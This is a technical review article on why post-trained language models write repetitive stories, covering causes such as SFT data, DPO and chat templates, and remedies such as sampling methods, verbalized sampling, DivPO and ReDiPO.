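When Slocum and colleagues asked a DPO-trained model for two-sentence stories about a doctor, it repeatedly used the name Dr. Amelia. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) tried to find out where such habits come from. They collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, using five plain requests such as "Write a story." At least one of 11 words, including Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper and clockmaker, appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Half the stories had a lighthouse, and 56% of Claude's were titled "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

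The models didn't get these proportions from human fiction. The name Elias appeared 2,428 times per million words in the generated stories, but 2.7 times per million in a collection of contemporary novels. The words were also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data. Hamilton and Mimno found 78,958 stories in its post-training data, and only 3.8% contained any of the 11 words. The share rose with each stage, from 3.0% in the SFT data to 8.0% in the DPO data and 10.9% in the reinforcement learning data.

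Preference training could explain the rest. If a reference model used one of these words in 8% of its stories, a reward lead of 0.45 at β = 0.1 would raise that to about 89%. Raters would have to prefer the lighthouse stories only 61% of the time to produce that lead. The study doesn't show that they did, because Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred answer in each pair of the DPO data. If the rejected answers were set in lighthouses too, the model would learn little about lighthouses from the pairs. A simple next step would be to check whether Elias appears more often in the preferred stories than in the rejected ones.

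Hamilton and Mimno do not settle on a cause, but they suggest another possibility. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about copyrighted characters or contain adult material. If training also teaches a model to avoid both, a harmless story about a lighthouse keeper may be one of the few patterns left. In that case, the repetition would come partly from safety training, even if raters had no preference for stories about lighthouses.

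### Narrow examples and chat formatting

Supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's stories before any rater compares them, because it trains the model to reproduce the range of subjects in its examples. In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time" and labelled features such as the setting, the genre and the main character's name. As model size increased, base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families wrote more varied stories, but the finished assistants built from them generally wrote less varied ones.

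A larger model can match its SFT data more closely, so if those data are narrow, it should lose more variety. Springer and colleagues tested this by training models with SFT alone. Models that fit the data more closely wrote less varied stories, and adding more SFT examples reduced variety further. They also trained models to write a short note on the topic before each answer, and excluded the notes from the SFT loss so that the choice of topic stayed close to what the models had learned in pretraining. These models lost far less variety, which is strong evidence that SFT can narrow a model's output by changing which topics it writes about, even without preference training.

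Chat templates may also narrow output. An assistant normally receives a request inside special markers that show where the user's turn ends and its own begins. Throughout post-training, it sees those markers with a limited kind of answer, so they may prompt the same kind of answer later. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, gave five post-trained models the same requests with and without the template, on nine tasks. Output was more varied without the template in 41 of the 45 comparisons. On one set of short story openings, Llama 3 8B's mean embedding distance was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it.

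One of the five, the SFT version of Tülu 3, had received no preference training. Its distance on the same openings rose from 0.39 to 0.56, so a template can have this effect without RLHF. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones helped only a little, and even plain speaker labels reduced variety. The layout of a conversation seems to matter more than the exact markers.

Leaving out the template can make a model perform worse. When Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model with the template and tested it without, its accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 39% to 24%, and its score for following precise instructions fell from 31% to 16%. Some of the extra variety in the stories may therefore have come from answers that ignored the request. A version they fine-tuned on plain requests from the start avoided these losses, scoring 44% on arithmetic and 31% on instructions. Its stories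 were still more varied than those of the version with the template, though only slightly on two of the three story tasks.

*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) suggests how a template could do this. It estimates a model's branching factor, the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step, as the exponential of the average entropy of its predictions. Post-training reduced the branching factor by a factor of two to five overall, and in some cases from 12 to 1.2 at the start of an answer. Giving a base model a short opening in an assistant's style also sharply reduced its branching factor. The researchers infer that post-training mostly steers a model onto predictable paths it had already learned. But the branching factor only measures the choice of tokens, and a model with few choices at each step could still produce many different plots.

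### Which predictions have held up

If the training objective causes the loss of variety, a larger β, the weight on the KL penalty, should preserve more of it. In *SuperHF* (2023), which fine-tunes a model on its own high-scoring answers, training without the penalty led to nearly identical answers. A weight of 0.35 kept the similarity between answers close to the base model's, though with slightly lower reward. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that strengthening the penalty increased variety more than raising the sampling temperature during training did. But Kirk and colleagues found that a heavier penalty reduced variety in summaries, and nobody has explained why. MARA, GX-Chen and colleagues' change to the rewards, increased variety, which also supports their diagnosis.

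Evidence from RLVR for the account of equally rewarded answers is mixed. Karouzos and colleagues found that RLVR reduced the Instruct version of Olmo 3's variety on school arithmetic by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's level, as Sinha and colleagues would expect when one correct method starts out more likely than the others. Yet RLVR slightly increased the Think version's average variety. The collapse predicted in theory may be too slow to matter in a training run of ordinary length.

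Typicality bias predicts that preference training will push a model towards text to which a base model already assigns high probability. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) tested successive checkpoints of OLMo-2 and Zephyr by having them write short stories and measuring how surprising each family's stories were under the other family's base model. Zephyr's stories became 24.9% less surprising after SFT and were still 24.0% less surprising after DPO. OLMo-2's stories became 9.2% less surprising after SFT and were still 7.0% less surprising after DPO. In both families, the whole drop came from SFT, and DPO slightly reversed it. This counts against typicality bias as the main cause of narrowing in these two families, although a set of unsurprising stories could still be varied.

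Nik Khah and Bahreini also had the checkpoints judge which of two stories was better. No trained checkpoint favored the more predictable story by even one percentage point more than its base model did, though with only ten prompts, the researchers couldn't rule out an increase of about five points on the most unequal pairs. Post-training doesn't seem to make model judges favor predictable stories much more, but human raters might still favor them. The decisive test would be to balance a preference dataset so that familiarity no longer predicts the winner, then train on it and see whether variety returns.

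Narrow SFT data is the best-supported explanation. Springer and colleagues changed the training and saw variety change with it, and Olmo 3's largest single loss of variety came at SFT, in the route that copied only two teacher models. But narrow SFT data can't explain the later losses at DPO, such as the more repetitive plots that Thennal D K and Hatzel found. Chat templates explain some of the sameness a user sees, but the studies of templates don't show how much of the base model's variety a plain request would recover.

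These causes also compound each other. The reference model is usually the SFT model, so outputs that SFT made common already have a high probability in π_ref. Suppose SFT raises one bear plot from 10% of stories to 60%, and raters then prefer it to the alternatives 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the plot would make up about 99% of stories at the optimum. If it had started at 10%, the same preference would have raised it to about 86%.

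## Getting variety from a model without retraining it

Someone who can't retrain a model can still change the sampling method, change the prompt, or switch to a different model. These options differ widely in price, so it helps to compare them by cost per usable idea, which is the total cost of a batch of answers divided by the number that are both good enough to use and different from each other. A setting that doubles the variety of a model's bear stories isn't worth much if most of them stop making sense halfway through.

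### Temperature, min-p and XTC

Raising the temperature doesn't make an answer cost more. Two other sampling methods, min-p and XTC, are also practically free, but they need access to the model's token probabilities, so they mostly suit people who run open models themselves.

Min-p discards every token whose probability is below a set fraction of the top token's. XTC, short for "exclude top choices", discards likely tokens instead. At randomly chosen steps, often half of them, it removes every token above a probability threshold, such as 10%, except the least likely of those tokens.

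The table uses invented probabilities for the token after "The bear". The last column combines 400 tokens that make no sense there, each starting at 0.01%.

| Setting | was | had | climbed | danced | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 50% | 30% | 12% | 4% | 4% |
| Temperature 1.5 | 27% | 19% | 11% | 5% | 37% |
| Temperature 1.5, then min-p at 0.1 | 44% | 31% | 17% | 8% | 0% |
| Min-p at 0.02, then XTC (on a step where it acts) | 0% | 0% | 75% | 25% | 0% |

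The higher temperature raises "danced" by only one point but the nonsense by 33. Even small risks add up over a story. If each token has a 0.1% chance of derailing the text, a 300-token story has a 74% chance of staying coherent. At 1% per token, that chance falls to 5%. Min-p makes higher temperatures usable by removing the nonsense, while XTC makes the model choose less likely words.

All three methods work on one token at a time, so they change wording more than ideas. Replacing "was" with "climbed" changes the sentence, but the same model writes the rest of the story and is still likely to produce the same plot. XTC can change an idea if it acts on a name or a setting. But it does nothing unless at least two tokens exceed the threshold, so if a model gives "Elias" a probability of 95%, XTC won't make any other name for the lighthouse keeper more likely.

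The case for min-p is also weaker than its popularity suggests. Its inventors reported that it gave better quality and diversity than older samplers. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (2025), by Rylan Schaeffer, Joshua Kazdan and Yegor Denisov-Blanch, found that the original human evaluation had omitted data and misused statistical tests. Their own analysis of that evaluation showed no advantage for min-p. On benchmarks, min-p did no better than other samplers once each had the same amount of tuning. There is little reason to expect more from it than from a well-chosen temperature.

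When any of these settings goes wrong, the text usually becomes incoherent. The quickest check is to read the endings first, because errors accumulate, and to look for invented words, sudden changes of language and characters whose names change. If more than a few stories in a batch fail, the extra variety is probably not worth the loss of coherence.

### Why sampling settings run out

In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to models' token probabilities. They call a token valid if it can lead to an acceptable answer, and they found two faults across 14 models. One is poor order calibration, in which the model's ranking mixes valid and invalid tokens, so any cut-off either loses good options or lets in bad ones. The other is poor shape calibration, in which a few valid tokens get nearly all the probability even when many others are just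 as good. GPT-5.5, for example, repeatedly named Valparaíso in Chile when asked for a random city.

To test the order, the researchers paused a model partway through an answer and tried many possible next tokens, including very unlikely ones. The model completed each version, and another language model judged whether the result made sense. Even the best possible cut-off excluded some good tokens or kept some bad ones, and this trade-off got worse at each of the three successive tokens they examined. Larger models did only slightly better.

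They then used these judgements to build an ideal filter, which allowed only valid tokens for the first two steps and didn't restrict the rest of the answer. Its answers had a mean embedding distance of 0.40, compared with 0.33 for top-k, which keeps a fixed number of the most likely tokens, 0.29 for min-p, and 0.25 for both top-p and no filter. Each ordinary method used the best settings that kept at least 80% of its answers valid. The scores varied a lot from case to case, so the order of the ordinary methods is uncertain. The filter isn't practical, since it requires completing an answer from every candidate token and judging the result. But it suggests that a model has more good ways to begin an answer than its sampling settings can reach.

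For shape, the paper proves a limit on what temperature can do. Suppose that valid tokens always rank first and that probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next. If at most a share ε of answers may be invalid, then

diversity ≤ e^(−m × c(ε))

Diversity here is the effective number of valid answers divided by the total number of valid answers, and m is the number of positions with more than one valid token. As ε approaches zero, c(ε) approaches log 2, so nearly error-free sampling loses at least half the possible variety at each of those positions. With ten such positions, the effective number of valid answers is at most about a thousandth of the total.

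Getting variety without errors is easier when someone knows how many valid options there are, which is possible for US states but not for stories about a bear. When the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B name a US state, keeping exactly the right number of top tokens and flattening their probabilities produced full variety with no errors.

These results cover the choice of tokens after a given prompt. Changing the prompt changes the model's token probabilities, so it may increase variety even when adjusting the sampling settings does not.

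### Asking for a list

A model that writes ten bear stories in one reply can avoid repeating the earlier ones, because they are part of the text it continues from. If someone asks for each story in a separate chat, the model has no information about the others.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared collecting answers one at a time with prompting for every answer the model could think of. It tested 18 open models on real user requests from NoveltyBench, with 50 answers per request. For a model picked at random, the average number of distinct answers rose from 13.7 with the first method to 27.8 with the second, but average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 out of ten.

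Liu and colleagues found that the quality of listed answers declined and became more erratic further down the list. On another set of prompts, listed answers were about a third as long as single ones. Short answers are fine for shop names, but a list of bear stories can easily turn into a list of summaries. Comparing the first few items with the last few is enough to spot the decline, and users can stop asking for more where it begins. For longer work, it is probably better to ask for a list of premises, pick the promising ones and request each story separately.

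### Verbalized sampling

Verbalized sampling means prompting a model for a list of answers, each with a probability. A prompt might read: "Write five short stories about a bear. Next to each one, estimate how likely you would be to give it, from 0 to 1. Only include stories you would rate below 0.10." The last sentence is optional and pushes the model towards less typical stories.

The reasoning starts from typicality bias, the preference for familiar text described earlier. If preference training has made a model give the most typical response to any prompt, that response depends on what the prompt asks for. "Write a story" produces the most typical story. "Write five stories" produces an ordinary list that doesn't show which stories are more common. *Verbalized Sampling* argues that asking for five stories with their probabilities produces something close to the spread of stories the model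 learned in pretraining.

The paper tested this on 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, with 30 answers per prompt and five per reply. The table gives the mean embedding distance as a percentage, averaged over nine models for poems and stories and ten for jokes.

| Task | One at a time | Plain list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.3 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
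| Jokes | 30.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |

In the paper's headline result, verbalized sampling produced output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one answer at a time. But asking for a plain list of answers achieved about 60% of that gain for stories, two-thirds for poems and 85% for jokes.

Stronger models generally benefited more. Stories by GPT-4.1 Mini dropped from 50.1 to 43.4 on a quality score given by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while those by OpenAI's o3 rose slightly, from 70.7 to 71.5. Asking for more answers per reply increased variety further but reduced quality. Each answer takes about as many tokens as in a plain list, since the probabilities add only a few.

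The paper also reports that verbalized sampling recovered 66.8% of the base model's diversity. That figure comes from poems by one model, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3. Its base model scored 45.4 for diversity. After DPO, the model scored 10.8 when asked for one poem at a time and about 30 with verbalized sampling. This is a large recovery, but the score counts bad poems as well as good ones, so it doesn't show how many of the lost good poems came back.

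The probabilities are mostly made up. Any particular 200-word story has almost no chance of appearing word for word, so 0.10 can at best describe a type of story. The researchers tried seven definitions of the number, including percentages, "confidence" and perplexity (on which a lower number means a more likely text), and none was clearly best overall. Lowering the limit increased variety, but it may work simply as a request to be unusual. Adding up the numbers can expose invented ones, because the probabilities of five different stories can't total more than 1. Another check is to ask the same question many times and compare the stated probabilities with how often each answer appears.

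The theory fits the results better on a simple factual question. When GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet listed US states with probabilities, their numbers were close to how often each state's name appears in a large collection of web pages. A plain list gave every state equal weight, so it matched the web pages less well. But someone who wants variety may prefer the plain list because it doesn't favour California.

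### Do the probabilities help?

Liu and colleagues left verbalized sampling out of their main experiments because they found it no better than asking the model for every possible answer. Their measure, diversity coverage, adds up the quality scores of the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible total. If 30 of 50 answers are distinct and each scores 4 out of 10, coverage is 120/500, or 24%.

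They compared the methods on GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, putting the instructions either in the user's message or in the system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions placed before the conversation. These are the coverage scores for 200 answers to each of NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts:

| Model and position of the instructions | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, user's message | 24.8% | 19.6% |
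| GPT-4o, system prompt | 16.9% | 17.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, user's message | 26.1% | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, system prompt | 24.6% | 25.5% |

Asking for probabilities lowered coverage when the request was in the user's message and raised it slightly when it was in the system prompt, where the original method puts it. For GPT-4o, the choice between the two plain-list prompts affected coverage more than asking for probabilities did. The test also differed from the original method by asking for all possible answers rather than five at a time.

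Much of the remaining disagreement arises because the two papers measured different things, and embedding distance can rise without any increase in distinct ideas. When *Verbalized Sampling* counted distinct correct answers to questions such as "Name a US state", its results were much closer to those of Liu and colleagues. Asking for one answer at a time covered 10% of the possible answers, asking for a plain list covered 64%, and verbalized sampling covered 67%.

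Human ratings give somewhat more support for asking for probabilities. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of stories 2.74 when the model wrote them one at a time, 2.76 when they came from a plain list and 3.06 when they came from verbalized sampling. For jokes, the scores were 1.83, 2.93 and 3.01. These tests were small, with only one model and 90 pairs per task. Still, together with the embedding results, they suggest that asking for probabilities is worth trying for stories and poems, while a plain list is enough for short answers.

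Karouzos and colleagues concluded, more pessimistically, that methods applied at inference (when the model is answering) can't undo the loss of diversity by themselves. Part of their evidence was the test in which Olmo 3 skipped its reasoning, which is a much weaker intervention than asking for several different answers in one reply. *PRISM* (2026) cites their work for the milder claim that diversity depends on training data and learned weights as well as decoding. The Tülu result fits both claims, because prompting recovered a lot of variety but still left the score a third below the base model's.

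Other prompts bring in variation from outside the model. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes String Seed of Thought, which uses random strings to vary the output. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that having a model think in different languages raises the limit on how varied its answers can be. Persona prompts work on a similar principle. The main risk with all of these is superficial variation, such as a bear story with a new narrator but the same plot, so it is best to compare one-sentence summaries rather than full texts.

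### Bringing back the base model

If the base model's weights are available, someone can use it instead of the assistant by putting a few sample stories in the prompt. The price per token is the same, but many drafts will be unusable. In the earlier invented example about programs, the base model needed 5.6 attempts for each distinct working program, against 2.5 for the preference-trained model. Using the base model makes sense mainly for large batches that are easy to filter reliably.

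An easier method is to use the assistant model without its chat template. Yun and colleagues found that this often increases variety. However, the model may then follow instructions less reliably.

The two models can also be combined. In a method called BARE, the base model writes drafts and an assistant model improves them. The assistant may edit out whatever made a draft unusual, but this is easy to see by comparing the premise before and after.

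Base-aligned model collaboration, which Yichen Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, switches between a base model and an aligned assistant within a single answer. A rule determines which model supplies each token, based on how uncertain the prediction is and what role the token plays in the sentence. In a story about a bear, the base model might supply the words for where the bear goes, while the assistant supplies the grammar around them. This addresses the shape problem because the base model usually spreads its probability more evenly at the points where a story could branch.

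Wang and colleagues reported a 21.3% joint improvement in diversity and quality with their best rule, and human raters also saw an improvement. The 21.3% is a gain on a combined score, so it doesn't mean 21.3% more usable stories. The method needs only one pass per answer, but both models have to be in memory, and running both at every token roughly doubles the computation. It also requires a matching pair of models, which rules out most commercial assistants. A typical failure would be a story that changes direction abruptly when the base model takes over, so that the text after it has to explain the change. Recording which model supplied each token makes these changes easy to find.

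### Sending each prompt to a different model

Liu and colleagues mainly propose a router, a small program that reads a request and picks the model likely to give the best set of answers. They trained it on 700 user requests, using records of how each of the 18 models had performed on them. The best single model had a coverage of 23.8%. No model was best for every request, so a perfect router would have raised coverage to 33.0%. The trained router reached 26.3%. It picked the best model only 24% of the time, but its other choices were often good enough to help.

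The router's gain over the best single model was not statistically significant on NoveltyBench's hand-written prompts, which it hadn't trained on. A version that chose two models per request and took half the answers from each did better, scoring 42.2%, compared with 38.3% for always using the same two models.

The router took two to three times as long as the best single model, mainly because it often chose larger models. It also produced slightly fewer distinct answers (38.1 out of 50, compared with 42.6), so each distinct answer took roughly 2.2 to 3.4 times as long. But the average quality of the distinct answers rose from 2.9 to 3.5 out of ten.

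The best single model was OLMo 2 1B, the smallest in its family. It beat GPT-5.4, which scored 21.1% with 27 distinct answers of much higher average quality. Diversity coverage can reward a long list of weak ideas over a short list of good ones, so counting only answers above a minimum quality would better suit anyone with high standards. With that measure, a router might choose different models, and its extra cost might be easier to justify.

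Without a router, a user can send the same request to two or three assistants. The cost rises with each one, and the gain may be small because models from different companies often produce the same ideas. To measure the gain, the user can merge the lists, remove the duplicates and count the usable ideas each additional assistant contributed.

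## Changing the preference pairs and the loss

A developer who can retrain a model can get more variety and still use preference training. To build DPO pairs, developers often sample several answers to a prompt, score them with a reward model and pair the best with the worst. This method doesn't account for how often the model already gives the winning answer, so a bear story that is both good and common becomes even more common. Most of the proposed fixes change which pairs the model learns from or how much each pair counts, and a few change the loss itself.

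### Preferring rare answers to common ones

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes only the choice of pairs. In its method, DivPO, the model writes many answers to a prompt and a reward model scores them. Answers near the top of the range of scores form a good pool, and answers near the bottom form a poor pool. A setting called ρ determines how much of the range each pool covers. DivPO then takes the rarest answer in the good pool as the winner and the most common answer in the poor pool as the loser, and trains the model with the usual DPO loss.

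Suppose a model suggests eight names for a bear in a children's story, with these invented rewards:

| Name | Times suggested | Reward | Pool at ρ = 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruno | 3 | 0.90 | Good |
| Marmalade | 1 | 0.75 | Good |
| Teddy | 1 | 0.60 | Neither |
| Bear | 2 | 0.25 | Poor |
| Qxbr | 1 | 0.10 | Poor |

The rewards span 0.80, a quarter of which is 0.20, so the good pool starts at 0.70 and the poor pool ends at 0.30. Ordinary DPO would pair Bruno with Qxbr, which makes the favourite name more likely. DivPO pairs Marmalade with Bear instead. If ρ were zero, the pools would shrink to the highest and lowest scores, and DivPO would choose the same pair as DPO.

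This pair doesn't count against Bruno directly. But if every acceptable name earned the same reward, Lanchantin and colleagues would put all of them in both pools, and Marmalade would then be preferred over Bruno. They tried three measures of rarity: word counts across the pool, the model's own probability for each answer, and a language model's choice of the most unusual answer.

For their first test, they asked versions of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 10,000 times to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job. The original model chose the name Astrid more than 10% of the time. On average, 24% of its valid names, cities and jobs were distinct. Training with DPO on fresh samples throughout lowered that share to 8.5%, while training with DivPO in the same way raised it to 54%. DivPO's share was therefore more than six times DPO's, and the paper's headline gain of 45.6% is the difference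 between the two in percentage points. Reward scores hardly changed. The test was easy, though, because training and testing used the same single prompt.

In the second test, the model had to list five words that could appear in a story with a given title. The table shows the results for 16 answers per title, with rarity measured by the model's own probability. The win rate is how often the reward model scored an answer above the original model's.

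| Model | Different words | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 47.8 | – |
| DPO | 31.1 | 83.5% |
| DivPO, ρ = 10% | 34.3 | 84.1% |
| DivPO, ρ = 30% | 54.3 | 67.7% |
| DivPO, ρ = 50% | 72.1 | 39.7% |

The paper's abstract reports a 74.6% increase in story diversity with similar win rates. But that increase was for lists of five words, not stories, and came at ρ = 30%, where the win rate was 16 points below DPO's. When the win rate was about the same as DPO's, diversity rose only 10%.

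The results on general requests were better. After training on 10,000 real prompts, DivPO at ρ = 40% produced 46% more different words than DPO. Most of that gap came from avoiding DPO's loss of variety, since DivPO produced only 4% more different words than the original model. These figures measure only wording, and Karouzos and colleagues found that wording can become more varied while meaning becomes more similar. DivPO won 42.3% of comparisons with GPT-4 Turbo's answers, against 41.3% for DPO, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

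### Giving unusual winners more weight

DivPO discards most of the answers it samples. *Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps all its pairs and multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. The weight depends on the winner's deviation, which is its mean distance from the other answers to the same prompt. The researchers subtract the smallest deviation for that prompt from each answer's deviation, then rescale the results to average 1. Four bear stories with deviations of 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 would get weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3. The model would learn nothing from a pair won by either of the first two, and the loss for a pair won by the last would be tripled. The researchers also weighted ORPO this way, applying the weight to both its imitation term and its preference term.

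They trained the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on about 421,000 stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum, and used upvotes to choose most of the winning stories. At least half the prompts had only two stories, which are always equally far from each other, so the weighting changed nothing for those prompts.

The best Llama model was trained with deviation calculated from both meaning and style. In tests with four stories per prompt, its stories differed in meaning almost as much as human ones. A reward model fitted to upvotes scored them only slightly below GPT-4o's. Compared with ordinary DPO, most weighted versions scored as high or higher on quality, but two scored lower.

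Human judges called the weighted model's sets of stories more diverse than GPT-4o's in every comparison. Against ordinary DPO, they called its sets more diverse in 62% of comparisons and less diverse in 26%. They also preferred its best story more often (50% to 34%), but that difference could be due to chance. The comparison with DPO is weak evidence because the judges were five of the paper's authors, they read summaries, and they agreed about diversity only slightly more than chance would predict. Ordinary DPO trained on the same data also produced more variety than GPT-4o by the automatic measures, so much of the weighted model's lead over GPT-4o probably came from training on stories by many different people.

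The weighted model may also get some of its variety from ignoring the prompt. One prompt began, "Why are you shaking, my love? You are king now." All four of GPT-4o's stories were about self-doubt in a new position of power. The weighted model wrote about a president who can't take a life, a couple sheltering from a storm, a child who meets spirits while diving, and a bear prince facing an arranged marriage. Judging by their one-sentence summaries, the storm and diving stories have little to do with kings.

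When Chung and colleagues limited the data to four stories per prompt, quality fell, probably because too many pairs had a weight of zero. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 restored the quality but reduced variety somewhat. The model's stories were still more varied than those from DPO or DivPO.

Ismayilzada, Laverghetta and colleagues (2025), in *Creative Preference Optimization*, extended the weight to four qualities of the winning answer:

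weight = λ₁ × diversity + λ₂ × novelty + λ₃ × surprise + λ₄ × quality

Diversity is the mean distance that Chung and colleagues used. Novelty is the average distance between the words in an answer, compared with the figure for the other answers. Surprise is the answer's perplexity under another language model, Gemma 2 27B, and quality is a reward model's score. The researchers scaled each measure from 0 to 1 and trained several versions with different values of λ.

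Adding the scores is risky because a garbled answer can get more weight than a good story. If each λ is 0.25, a garbled answer that scores 0 for quality and 1 for everything else gets a weight of 0.75, while a good story that scores 0.6 for everything gets 0.6. Multiplying originality by value, as Kim and Runco propose, would avoid this. The main protection is that the weight applies only to winners, and people decided which answers won. The data came from more than 30 psychological tests of creativity, and at least two people rated each answer. The English part yielded about 42,000 pairs.

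Ismayilzada and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct this way. They report that the resulting models gave more novel, diverse and surprising answers than models trained with SFT or ordinary DPO, and than GPT-4o, while quality stayed high. Training rewarded those same qualities, so automatic scores for them were likely to rise. The human ratings and the improvement on NoveltyBench are better evidence that the method works.

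### Keeping length out of the comparison

Choosing pairs by rarity can also change the length of a model's answers. In *Diverse, not Short*, Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues (2025) built DivPO pairs from a collection of five-sentence stories, using entropy to choose the rare ones. The preferred stories were on average 50 words shorter than the rejected ones, so a model trained on these pairs could learn to write shorter stories instead of different ones.

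The bias can also favor long answers. In Lanchantin and colleagues' test on general requests, DivPO at ρ = 50% gave answers twice as long as DPO's, and DivPO's win rate fell to 31%. The answers probably grew longer because each added token lowers an answer's total probability, which makes long answers count as rare.

Deshpande and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Olmo 2 7B write short stories that included three set words, then redraft them with instructions to avoid common repetitions. A redraft became the winner over its own first draft only if it matched or exceeded the median first draft's quality score, beat its own first draft on both quality and entropy, and stayed within five words of that draft's length. From 200,000 pairs of drafts per model, the researchers kept the 3,000 with the largest gains in entropy. The winners in this set were only about one word shorter than the losers.

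Training on these pairs took about two hours on one GPU. It increased variety in wording and meaning on four tasks, including story writing and the Alternative Uses Test. Quality fell slightly on some tasks and rose on others. Pairs generated by the 7-billion-parameter Olmo model also increased variety in the 13-billion-parameter version, so a developer may not need to generate data with the larger model.

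### Bringing back answers the assistant no longer gives

If an assistant suggests Bruno every time, choosing pairs from its own answers can't make Marmalade more likely. Samuel, Chang and Iyyer (2026), in *Recovering Diversity Without Losing Alignment*, therefore also sample from the base model. Their method, ReDiPO, has five steps:

1. The base model and the assistant each write 16 answers to a prompt.
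2. The assistant rewrites the base model's answers in its own style, with instructions to keep the topic.
3. A language model removes unsafe answers, and a reward model removes those that score well below the assistant's average.
4. An embedding model measures each remaining answer's distance from its nearest neighbour.
5. The program pairs answers with similar rewards, makes the more distant one the winner, and keeps the quarter of pairs with the largest gap in distance.

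Using the distance to the nearest neighbour instead of the average distance matters when an unusual idea appears twice. If two of 20 stories about bears have the same plot set on the moon, both are far from the other stories on average, but each scores close to zero because the two are so similar.

Samuel and colleagues trained three assistants with ordinary DPO on the resulting pairs, using about 5,500 prompts for open questions, brainstorming and creative writing. The table shows how many of ten answers were distinct on NoveltyBench.

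| Model | Base | Assistant | After DPO | After DivPO | After ReDiPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 8.78 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 2.57 | 6.00 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 8.17 | 5.57 | 5.17 | 5.23 | 7.43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.79 | 5.16 | 3.67 | 4.97 | 7.42 |

ReDiPO recovered between 55% and 72% of the gap between the assistant and its base model. DivPO added nothing, although the researchers didn't try the version that samples fresh answers during training, which had done best at inventing people. The result is still strong evidence against DivPO because the test measured distinct answers instead of distinct words.

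The effect on quality varied by model. Qwen's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, fell from 7.45 to 7.04 out of ten. Llama followed precise instructions 68% of the time, down from 74%. Olmo improved slightly on both tests. All three models complied with slightly fewer harmful requests, but the differences could be due to chance. The quality tests used other prompts and didn't compare sets of answers, so they don't show whether the additional answers on NoveltyBench were as good as the usual ones.

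The rewriting step sometimes loses the idea it should preserve. In a check of 30 answers per model, 93% of Olmo's rewrites and 87% of Llama's kept the topic at least partly, but only 70% of Qwen's did.

Samuel and colleagues also compared ReDiPO with Chung and colleagues' weighted DPO by training Qwen3 4B on prompts from the Reddit collection. Weighted DPO gave more distinct answers (6.83, compared with 5.88). But it scored 5.29 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.38 for ReDiPO, and complied with 30% of harmful requests, compared with 7.5%. Chung and colleagues designed their method for fiction, so its weaker results as a general assistant are not very surprising. ReDiPO is the safer choice for a model that also has to do other work.

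### Splitting the KL penalty

The methods above leave DPO's formula alone or only multiply it by a weight. Slocum and colleagues changed the KL penalty inside it, which they blame for giving the majority's favourite answer far too much probability. KL divergence is the difference between two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π, π_ref) − H(π)

H(π) is the entropy of the trained model, which is high when it spreads its probability over many answers. H(π, π_ref) is the cross-entropy, which is high when the trained model writes text that the reference model would rarely produce. Ordinary RLHF gives both the same weight, β, so a developer can't ask for more variety without also holding the model closer to the reference. Soft Preference Learning gives entropy a weight of its own, α, and maximizes

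average reward + α × H(π) − β × H(π, π_ref)

The best possible model is then

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/α) × e^(R(y)/α)

In the earlier example of an 80% majority, the favourite story's share falls from 99.9999% at α = 0.1 to about 94% at α = 0.5 and exactly 80% at α = 1. The change also helps answers that started out rare. If α is twice β, a plot that was 15 times as common as an equally good one becomes only 3.9 times as common, instead of staying 15 times as common.

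The ratio α/β works like a temperature for whole answers. At a ratio of 2, each answer's probability is proportional to the square root of its probability under DPO, so two plots with probabilities of 90% and 10% would move to 75% and 25%. Changing the ratio keeps whole answers in the same order of probability, whereas ordinary temperature can reorder them because it acts on one token at a time.

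Preserving the order isn't enough to keep out nonsense, because there are far more bad texts than good ones. Suppose a million garbled stories each have a probability of one in a trillion under DPO, or one in a million altogether. Taking square roots and rescaling would raise their share to about 44% of the output, with the two good plots sharing the rest. Real training never reaches this ideal solution, but the example helps explain why a high ratio could harm quality. Slocum and colleagues found that quality dropped at high ratios, and suggested noisy data as one reason. Raters disagreed on 37% of comparisons in the study's dataset.

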